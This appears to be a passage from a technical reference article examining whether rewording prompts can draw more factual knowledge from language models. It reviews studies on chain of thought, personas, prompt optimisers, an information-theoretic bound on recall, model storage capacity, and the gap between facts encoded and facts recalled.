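On eight models run without built-in reasoning, the five techniques that asked for reasoning raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points over a plain question. Prompts to think step by step, make a plan or invent similar problems first showed no measurable difference from one another. On four models that already reasoned, no technique helped. Turning on built-in reasoning often raised accuracy more than any change in wording did. It added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4, though only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

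In one of the eight techniques, which closely resembles generated knowledge, the model writes a background document about the question and then answers from it. Preet and colleagues found that this lowered the reasoning models' accuracy by 2.95 points. Their version had the same model write and read a single document, whereas Liu and colleagues generated many statements with one model and let another choose among them. With only one document, a mistake in the background can easily carry over into the answer. A reasoning model can also recall relevant facts as it works, so a separate background step has less to add.

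Models' tendency to reason without being asked also makes it harder to measure what a prompt does. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), 29 open models still gave long answers about a third of the time when told never to show any working. Many of these answers contained reasoning. The researchers therefore tried a stricter comparison, in which they wrote the start of the answer and cut the model off after a few more words. On competition maths, chain of thought improved the commercial model Qwen4-Max by 2.7 points over the answers it gave when told not to show working, but by 16.0 points over the cut-off answers.

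In some cases, reasoning could therefore help recent models a lot even though prompting for it adds little, because the models now reason without being asked. Unprompted reasoning doesn't seem to explain the lack of improvement on reading tests. Ariel and colleagues also used HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, and supplied ten passages with each question. The median gain from chain of thought was 0.7 points, even though only about 6% of the direct answers of up to 64 tokens contained any reasoning.

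### Expert personas

Many users begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert in some field. This instruction adds no facts about the question, so it is a fairly clean test of whether framing alone can improve recall.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas made recall worse. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. The researchers tested six models, including small ones such as Mistral-7B, and the size of the drop varied between them. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another language model marks out of ten, expert personas raised the score for extracting information from a text by 0.65 and lowered the score for humanities questions by 0.20.

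These results look like the 2022 pattern, but other categories don't fit it. Scores for science and engineering questions rose by 0.60, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the marking model giving higher scores to answers that were more tidily structured but contained no new facts. Maths and coding scores fell, even though maths problems generally contain all the information needed to solve them. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly found the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, but when given a mathematician persona, it added three and six to get nine outcomes.

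The researchers suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Longer personas did more damage, which fits this explanation, but that could also happen if any extra text distracts a small model. In the models trained on reasoning examples, every persona improved the scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever expertise it named, so the named expertise probably didn't cause the improvement.

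A single score can hide this kind of trade-off. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found that gains in apparent expertise tended to come with a loss of clarity. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that irrelevant descriptions of the person asking lowered some models' accuracy on biomedical research questions by up to 55% relative to the original, while descriptions that matched the topic sometimes helped. Framing can evidently make answers much less accurate, but it is an unreliable way to improve them.

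### Automatic prompt optimisers

If the right wording could bring out much more knowledge, a prompt optimiser should be able to find that wording. This is a program that writes variations of a prompt, scores each one on sample questions and keeps the best. Some optimisers also use a language model to revise the instructions based on the wrong answers.

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested four types of optimiser, mainly on the model qwen3.8-flash. On 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, five versions of the prompt all scored between 85% and 87%. The optimiser that learns from mistakes went through 28 rounds of revision without finding a change worth keeping. On a selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many fields, the same optimiser wrote useful-looking rules about chemical notation. But every prompt, including the original, led to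 two or three correct answers out of 30.

Yang and Li conclude that optimisers can fix errors of format but can't make up for missing knowledge. The second claim is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it. Questions on both tests require difficult reasoning as well as specialist facts, so when prompts score the same, we can't tell which of the two the model lacked.

The only clear improvement was on a financial analysis task with GPT-6. The paper reports a gain of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its printed scores of 0.70 and 0.89 imply a gain of 0.19. Part of the gain was an artefact, because the optimiser had inferred some of the scoring rules from its failures and written them into the prompt. The researchers attribute about 0.035 to this and the rest to better instructions. The final test had only 20 examples, so the exact split is uncertain.

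The effect of optimising a prompt also depends on which edits the optimiser makes. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined optimised prompts across several models and tests. Results on maths and on questions combining several facts tended to be worse when edits made the prompt more complicated, while results on logic tended to be better with step-by-step instructions. This was an observational study, so the edits may not have caused all of these differences.

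*Beyond Elicitation* (2025) argues that optimisers of this kind can only draw on knowledge already in the model, and proposes adding specialist knowledge to the prompt as part of the optimisation. Adding knowledge goes beyond rewording as defined here.

### Rephrasing the question

In recent tests, simple rephrasing hurts more often than it helps, at least when nobody selects the best version. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two models with about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points when the questions were paraphrased. Paraphrasing sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one, but the reverse happened more often. The two models took turns paraphrasing and answering, so clumsy paraphrases may account for some of the loss.

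Familiarity with the test may explain more. Popular test questions can appear in training data, and models can memorise the answers along with the exact wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found some sign of this, as older tests tended to have more models that scored higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, but the trend was not statistically significant. Paraphrasing the questions left the ranking of the models much the same.

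None of this fairly tests the 2022 method, which changed the type of question and combined several answers. A closer descendant is Rephrase and Respond, a 2023 technique in which the model restates a question in its own words before answering. Ariel and colleagues list it among published claims about which models benefit from a technique. Its inventors compared it with plain questions that allowed a free reply, and reported the largest gains for GPT-4 and modest ones for the much smaller Vicuna.

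### Have the gains on reading tasks shrunk?

Gains from better prompts have probably shrunk with newer models. Many of the biggest gains in 2022 came from getting a model to attempt the task at all, and newer models usually do that with a plain instruction. On the contract extraction task that Yang and Li used, qwen3.8-flash already scored 0.977 out of 1 with the initial prompt. Neither a hand-written prompt nor a cautious optimiser improved on that score, and a less cautious optimiser lowered it to 0.17 in one of three runs.

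Other tasks whose prompts contain most of what the model needs show a similar change. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), a set of strict rules for solving school maths problems helped GPT-4o, but GPT-5 did worse with the rules than with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. For programming, *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports that worked examples and chain of thought helped GPT-4o less than they had helped earlier models, or not at all. Qwen models still benefited from some of the older techniques, so the change doesn't apply to every newer model.

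Worked examples can now lower accuracy because, besides showing a model the answer format, they can discourage it from reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved maths problems in the prompt, showing only the final answers, accuracy on school maths fell by 5.7 points on average. Without the examples, the models had given long replies to 44% of the questions despite a request for the answer alone. The examples cut that to 4%, which removed much of the reasoning. When the researchers prevented reasoning both with and without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

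If reading tasks have lost most of the gains they once got from better prompts, that loss has narrowed the contrast with recall, where prompts help no more than before. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which repeats the 2022 comparison by reformulating both reading tasks and closed-book questions for the same current models.

Format errors haven't disappeared either. A 125-billion-parameter Qwen model that Ariel and colleagues tested left out the required box around its answer in 81% of direct replies on school maths. Strict scoring would have marked all those replies wrong, and any prompt that restored the box would have appeared to make the model far better at maths.

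## Why can no rewording supply a fact the model never stored?

A clearer prompt can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Zhao and colleagues proved a formal version of this in a 2025 paper, revised in 2026. Their theorem covers rewording, chains of prompts and longer thinking, because in each case the output can depend on an outside fact only through the model's parameters.

### Arbitrary facts

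The theorem matters most for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Zhao and colleagues call a fact arbitrary if, without specific evidence, each of the m possible answers to a question c is equally likely to be right, so Pr(A = r | c) = 1/m for every candidate r. The answers to different questions must also be independent, so learning one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's. Few real facts fit this definition exactly. For instance, a band's first venue is more likely to be in its home city than elsewhere.

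### From the fact to the answer

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit when yes and no are equally likely, so identifying one of 1,024 equally likely answers takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X.

Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T the transcript of everything that a prompting method sends to the model and gets back, and R the final output. The argument has three steps:

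1. The fact can affect the model only through training. If the training text contains no trace of an arbitrary fact, then I(A; M | c) = 0.
2. The method sends a query, reads the reply, and may use it to choose the next query. Each query depends only on the question and the exchange so far, and each reply depends only on the query and the model (plus chance in both cases). For someone who already knew the model's parameters, the transcript would hold no further information about A.
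3. The method works out its final output from the question and the transcript, so the output can't add anything either.

The four therefore form a chain, A → M → T → R, in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The data-processing inequality, a standard result, states that information about the start of such a chain can shrink along the way but never grow:

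I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

The output can't contain more information about the answer than the model does.

### Rewording as a special case

A reformulated prompt is one query that depends only on the original question, or two queries if the model does the rewriting itself. The prompt chains of Arora and colleagues produce a longer transcript, but all their votes come from the same model. The calibration method of Zhao and colleagues also reads the probabilities that the model assigns to each option, so the theorem covers it too. Worked examples about other subjects may show the model what kind of answer to give, but they contain no information about an arbitrary fact.

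All this assumes that whoever writes the queries doesn't use the answer. A person who knows the answer can easily break this assumption, for example by asking which Manchester club, named after a seaside walkway, hosted the first Oasis show. This looks like a rewording, but the walkway clue reveals much of the answer. A user also supplies information by asking "are you sure?" only after wrong answers, or by asking twenty times and picking the reply they recognise as correct. Pass@k can likewise exceed the theorem's limit on accuracy, because the grader uses an answer key to find a correct sample.

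Adding a hint to the prompt amounts to retrieval by hand. *Beyond Elicitation* describes a method for doing this in which a second model compares the first model's mistakes with the right answers, identifies the missing facts, and adds them to the prompt. Across 15 knowledge-heavy tests, the method improved results by about 6% on average over other methods. Optimisers that searched for better wording produced marginal gains or made results worse.

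### The bound in numbers

Fano's inequality converts a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. Suppose we see the model's output and want to know the right answer. Finding out whether the output is right takes at most one bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability Pₑ, finding the right answer takes at most another log₂ m bits. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the output is therefore at most 1 + Pₑ log₂ m bits. It is also at least log₂ m − I(A; M | c), because the output can't remove more uncertainty than the model's stored information allows. Combining the two gives:

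Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + 1) / log₂ m

If there are 1,024 possible answers and the model has stored nothing about which is correct, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/10, or 90%. If it has stored five bits, its error rate is at least 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The table compares this bound with the error rate of the best possible guess, calculated for this reference.

| Possible answers | Bits stored | Minimum error from the bound | Error of the best possible guess |
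|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 5 | 40% | about 40% to 97% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The bound is loose when the model has stored nothing. With 1,024 possible answers, the bound puts the error rate at no less than 90%, but a pure guess is wrong 1,023 times in 1,024. For yes-or-no questions, the bound is zero, so it excludes no error rate.

With five bits stored, the error rate depends on what those bits are. They might narrow 1,024 candidates to 32 equally likely ones, in which case the best guess is still wrong 31 times out of 32. But a model that names the right answer 60% of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, also holds about five bits. Partial knowledge often narrows the candidates without making one stand out. For example, knowing that a birthday is in autumn removes two bits of uncertainty but leaves about 91 possible dates.

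By the same reasoning, the hallucination rate is at least the share of questions the model answers minus (I(A; M | c) + 1) / log₂ m. If there are 1,024 possible answers and the model has stored nothing, a model that answers 80% of the questions must get at least 70% of the full set wrong. A prompt that makes the model more willing to answer will mostly add wrong answers. Several of the 14 models that Zhao and colleagues tested answered more questions, and got more wrong, when they thought for longer.

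When some answers are more likely than others, guessing works better and the bound is weaker. Zhao and colleagues replace the log₂ m bits of initial uncertainty with the entropy H(A | c), which is smaller when the likely answers are easy to predict:

Pₑ ≥ (H(A | c) − I(A; M | c) − 1) / log₂ m

If one of the 1,024 answers is right 90% of the time and the rest share the other 10%, the lower bound on error with nothing stored falls to about 5%. A model that always gives the common answer is wrong 10% of the time. Rewording the prompt could therefore raise accuracy even on facts the model never stored, by leading it to guess the most likely answer.

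### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits how accurate a model can be, but it doesn't determine how close a model gets to that limit. A model could store all ten bits and still answer wrongly every time. There is evidence that leading models store most of the facts researchers have tested them on, and for those facts the theorem allows accuracy to improve considerably.

The inequality also doesn't prevent a model from deducing things it never read. It still holds in such cases, but I(A; M | c) includes everything anyone could in principle work out from the parameters, however long that took. In a maths problem, the question alone fixes the answer, so there is no uncertainty for stored facts to remove and the bound is trivial. The difficulty is in the calculation, where chain of thought helps most.

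Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of difficulty. A question is compute-limited if the model has enough information but fails to extract or use it, so more computation can help. It is information-limited if the model lacks the information, so more computation alone can't help. Many questions involve both, such as the one about the years between the first Oasis show and the Knebworth concerts. Thinking can help with the subtraction, and perhaps with recalling a stored date.

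A search tool adds an outside source, O, to the chain, which becomes A → (M, O) → T → R. The ceiling rises to the combined information in the model and the source. Extra thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy only when Zhao and colleagues gave it a search tool.

The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply to a particular question. I(A; M | c) is an average over the ways the facts and the training could have turned out, and nobody can calculate it by inspecting a finished model. If longer thinking doesn't help, the fact may be missing, or the model may have stored it in a form that the extra thinking didn't reach.

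### How much a model can store

Further training can supply a missing fact without any change to the prompt. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) describes asking new models over three years what they knew about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked the same question, listed 19 real challenges from 2023.

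A model may lack some facts because it doesn't have room to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training models from scratch on invented biographies. They generated the facts at random, so they knew how many bits the full set contained and could calculate from a model's accuracy the minimum it must have stored. Models reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

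At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. A birthday without the year takes about 8.5 bits, or a little over four parameters.

Other methods give different figures. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar test on another family of models. Measured capacity evidently depends on the design of the model and the test, and none of these figures shows how much space a commercial model devotes to facts.

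Allen-Zhu and Li also found that junk text in the training data reduces a model's capacity to store rare facts more than common ones. When they mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker before the useful text, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one because the model learned which text to store.

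Larger models still know more obscure facts. Li compared 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 questions that a model shouldn't be able to answer by reasoning, such as what year a museum opened. The logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number in use.

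Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which probably makes the link with size look stronger than it is. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones were not significantly better at recalling facts than older ones of the same size. Better training methods have made small models much better at reasoning but don't seem to have made them much better at storing obscure facts.

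### How often the training text repeats a fact

In Gu and colleagues' experiments, recall improved when more training documents contained the answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, had found the same pattern in much larger models. They used software to identify the people, places and things named in several large training sets. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

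The document counts are rough, since only a third of the sample that Kandpal and colleagues read contained enough information to answer the question. Questions about rare facts might also be harder, but people who could see a relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, but barely changed on those with few because the first model had already done badly on them.

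They also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts as well as people do. Their analysis gives more than 10¹⁸ parameters, although the paper's introduction mentions 10¹⁵ for competitive accuracy. Both estimates come from extending a straight line to models thousands or millions of times larger than their largest, so neither deserves much weight.

If many of the birthdays in a large collection of text appear exactly once, many others probably don't appear at all. Statisticians use this reasoning, called Good–Turing estimation, to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Kalai and colleagues apply it to language models and conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to a model that has only learned to imitate its training text. Later training can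 teach it to decline to answer instead.

An earlier version of this argument, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), implies that models have no such statistical reason to invent the titles of academic papers, presumably because few titles appear only once. They invent them anyway. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 of them against library databases. For 16 models of known size, the following formula explained 60% of the variation in how accurate the references were:

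quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of academic works on the topic, which stands in for how often the training text mentions it. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1, and the other Greek letters are constants fitted to the data. In the steep part of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 0.22 among Llama models. A tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raised it by about 0.08.

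Smith and colleagues suggest that models store facts in overlapping patterns, that repetition strengthens a fact's pattern, and that larger models have less interference between patterns. Their data fit this explanation but don't exclude others. The models also chose which references to list, so the scores may reflect the papers they had memorised best. If this explanation is right, there is no sharp line between stored and unstored facts, and the theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that recovers a weakly stored one.

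### Storing facts or looking them up

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, derived a similar limit by counting. They presented the work at ICLR in 2026 under the title *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. If it must be able to memorise any possible database, each database needs a setting of its own. The number of parameters therefore has to satisfy:

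P ≥ (number of names / b) × Σ log₂ |Vₐ|

Here |Vₐ| is the number of possible values for attribute a, such as birthplace, and the sum is over all attributes. The number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts.

They then proved that this limit does not apply to a model with a database tool. A transformer (the standard design for language models) with at most eight layers can identify which attribute a question asks about, copy the name into a query, and copy the result into its answer. The size it needs depends on the number of attributes, not the number of names or values.

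This proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training will produce it. It also assumes that questions have a fixed format and that the database returns the right value for every correctly written query, which a web search does not guarantee.

Houliston and colleagues tested both results on very small models, with up to 600,000 parameters, and invented biographies. Models that had to memorise needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact. By this reference's calculation, that is roughly one bit per parameter, within the range of the other capacity estimates. Models with a database needed no additional parameters beyond about 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, they tended to memorise the answers and did badly on a new database, but with more they learned a general lookup procedure.

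The researchers also made some facts predictable by giving members of the same family the same birthplace, address and occupation. The memorising models then needed fewer parameters, as the theory predicts for facts that are not arbitrary.

In a further experiment, they trained existing Llama and SmolLM models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on up to 50,000 invented facts. Memorising the facts made the models, especially the smaller ones, worse at an unrelated test of choosing a plausible ending for a text. Learning to query a database usually took fewer than 20 training steps and had almost no effect on that test, but every answer then requires an extra query.

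In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) make a related argument about arithmetic. They argue that a model checking whether a + b = c for numbers below M must memorise an amount of information that grows with M³ if it has no tool, but nothing if it has a calculator. This holds only if the model treats every sum as a separate fact, since a model that has learned to add doesn't need a table of sums. Their experiment is more convincing. When Llama models checked calculations with more and more three-digit numbers, the one with 1 billion parameters became much less accurate, while the one with 3 billion held steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of its decline.

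## How much do models store but fail to say?

The limit on rewording applies only to facts that a model hasn't stored. If most wrong answers concern facts that it has stored, better prompts could in principle fix many of them. Calderon and colleagues measured how often this is the case, and concluded that the strongest models they tested made factual errors mainly because they failed to recall facts they had stored.

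### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues tested what models store by looking at their behaviour. They used Wikipedia sentences because developers almost always train on Wikipedia. If a model can finish a sentence when given the text that leads up to it, they take this as evidence that the model has stored, or "encoded", the fact.

One of their 2,150 facts comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band. Three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The benchmark, called WikiProfile, includes six open questions about each fact:

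- Two encoding tests supply the article's text up to the missing name. In one the model continues the sentence, and in the other it answers a question placed after the text.
- Two direct questions ask for the bassist's name without the article's text. One keeps close to the article's wording, and the other is conversational ("the three guys from Friends Again").
- Two reverse questions, again in both styles, give Paterson's name and ask for the band.

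The model answers each question eight times, and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, always with thinking switched off. It knows the fact only if it passes all four of the other questions. This gives five profiles:

- **Direct recall:** encoded, and known without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** encoded, but known only with thinking.
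- **Recall failure:** encoded, but not known even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure:** neither encoded nor known.
- **Inference without encoding:** not encoded, but known with thinking, perhaps because the model worked the answer out from other facts.

### What the models had stored

Calderon and colleagues profiled 13 models. The table shows eight of them, with figures as percentages of all facts. The last column, calculated for this reference, covers only the facts that a model did not recall directly and gives the share it had still encoded.

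| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding | Encoded share of facts not recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 87 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 | 63 |
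| Gemma 3, 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 | 53 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 | 36 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 | 14 |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%. Thinking cut these figures to 12% and 11%. GPT-5.2 encoded 92%, slightly fewer than GPT-5, so a newer model doesn't always store more.

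For Google's open Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as size grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures became more common. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling improves storage but not necessarily recall. However, a model that has stored more facts also has more that it can fail to recall. As a share of the facts each model had encoded, direct recall rose from about 6% in the smallest Gemma to about 47% in the largest, even though the larger model's encoded facts presumably included more obscure ones.

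### Rare facts

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

Multiplying these rates shows that the model recalled about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. Little of this difference comes from storage. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, and recalled the encoded rare facts at the same rate as before, the 60% would have risen only to 63%.

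Kandpal and colleagues attributed models' trouble with long-tail facts to difficulty learning them, but the extra documents that raised accuracy in their experiments could have improved recall as well as storage. Their explanation still seems right for small models. The popularity gap was substantially larger for recall than for encoding in all but the three smallest Gemma models, out of 13 models tested.

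*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted how often names appeared in the public training data of the OLMo 2 family of models, instead of relying on page views. Its four-option multiple-choice questions covered people, places and concepts whose names appeared exactly once in that data. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% correctly and the 32-billion-parameter model 68%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the options may have been easy to rule out, but the result suggests that models can retain something from a single mention.

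### Changing the wording

In the WikiProfile result most relevant to reformulation, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in how often models passed the article-style and conversational versions of the same question. This held for all 104 comparisons after correction for the number of tests. The comparisons covered 13 models, with and without thinking, on four types of question (direct, reverse, and a multiple-choice version of each).

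The models had encoded many facts that they weren't recalling, so better wording had plenty of room to help, but neither style of question brought out noticeably more of them. This is stronger evidence against rewording than a null result on a very hard test would be.

The tests could still have missed smaller effects. They compare overall pass rates, so a new wording could fix some answers and spoil as many others without changing the total. Rewording a question that a model has just got wrong may therefore still produce a different answer, and sometimes a right one. The correction for multiple tests was also strict. If the tests treated the two sets of answers as independent samples, one model's pass rates would have had to differ by roughly 5 or 6 points for a single comparison to be significant, by this reference's estimate. For comparison, GPT-J gained 5.9 points on Natural Questions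 in the 2022 experiments.

Both versions were also plain, open questions, so the comparison tests only a change of style. It doesn't cover worked examples or the larger changes in Ask Me Anything, such as having the model write some background first. Ye and colleagues found that five worked examples raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo's accuracy on names seen once from 54% to 63%, but made no real difference to the 32-billion-parameter model.

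Ye and colleagues argue that examples help only with knowledge a model already has, but their evidence for this is weaker. Examples raised the smaller model's accuracy by 3.5 and 6.0 points on two sets of questions about its training data, and by 1.8 and 3.7 points on two sets about later events. The later questions were also harder than typical news questions, because the researchers kept only those that all three OLMo models consistently failed in open-ended form.

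Wording can matter far more when the prompt contains a false statement that competes with the model's memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026, *Memory vs. Context?*) tested 31 models on questions about facts such as capital cities, with a contradictory statement in the prompt. Rephrasing the question alone could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 80 percentage points. The model has two candidate answers in this case, and the phrasing affects which one it gives. When there is no competing text, the difficulty is producing the right answer at all.

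### Turning the question round

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models further on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one saying that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. When a prompt then described the film's director, the models were no more likely to produce her name than random words. The same problem occurs with facts about real people. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gives the example of GPT-4, which had learned about both Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but had difficulty producing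 his name when given hers.

Part of the cause is how models are trained. When a text names a director before the film, next-token prediction trains a model to produce the film from the name, but not the name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* reports that GLM, which was trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero.

Training on more ordinary text doesn't remove the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that it persists after trillions of tokens because many facts appear only a few times and may never appear in both orders. They trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tests.

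Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. When models chose from four possible answers, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. They infer that the models had stored the connection in both directions.

That inference is doubtful, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question indirectly. Given "Love and Money" as an option, it can go from the band to its bassist, the direction in which it learned the fact, and check whether the name matches. It could answer correctly without having stored any link from Paterson to the band. The result does show that the model has enough information to recognise the right answer. Whether the missing link counts as a failure of storage or of recall depends partly on how those terms are defined.

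Either way, a user usually can't solve the problem by reversing the question. Someone who wants to know which band Paterson helped to form would already need to know the band's name to ask the easier question.

### How far to trust the encoding test

In the encoding tests, the text before the missing answer has a median length of 100 words, and a capable model might infer the answer from it without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude such cases. For example, they would reject a sentence saying that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa, because the city reveals the country. They also ran the tests with thinking switched off.

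The smallest Gemma model was given the same passages as the others but encoded only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers can't be obvious from the text. A larger model, though, stores much more about the surrounding subject and could use it to narrow down the possible answers. Similar passages about events after a model's training cutoff would give a cleaner measure of guessing, because the model couldn't have stored those facts.

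The pass mark for knowing a fact is also stricter than the one for encoding it. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model had a 92% chance of passing each question, with or without the article's text, and each result was independent. It would encode over 99% of the facts and know 72%, which is very close to Gemini 3 Pro's actual scores. A gap of this size could therefore appear even if the article's text made no difference. Results for the same fact are surely related, which shrinks this effect in practice but doesn't eliminate it.

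About half of GPT-5's apparent recall problem comes from requiring correct answers to the reverse questions as well as the direct ones. It failed at least one of the four questions for about 35% of its encoded facts, but at least one of the two direct questions for only 17%. The choice of threshold seems to matter less. When the researchers required nearly every answer to be right, the leading models still counted as encoding almost all the facts.

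The choice of facts is a more serious limitation. All come from Wikipedia, and the researchers dropped short page summaries and any question for which a web search suggested more than one answer. Even the "rare" facts therefore concern subjects prominent enough to have a substantial encyclopedia entry. Encoding failures might be far more common for facts about a company's internal history or a minor court case.

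Smith and colleagues tested models on academic references and found that, on topics with little literature, smaller models mostly invented references that followed a template. This test can't distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it fails to recall, but the results give no reason to think that models have stored 95% of the facts in every field.

### Right answers that never appear

Researchers can also look for unexpressed knowledge in a model's internal activity. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the official answer if it wasn't among them.

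They then scored each candidate answer in two ways. External scores use the probabilities that the model outputs, such as the probability of writing that answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on other questions to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. For each question, they measured knowledge by pairing every correct candidate with every incorrect one:

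K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

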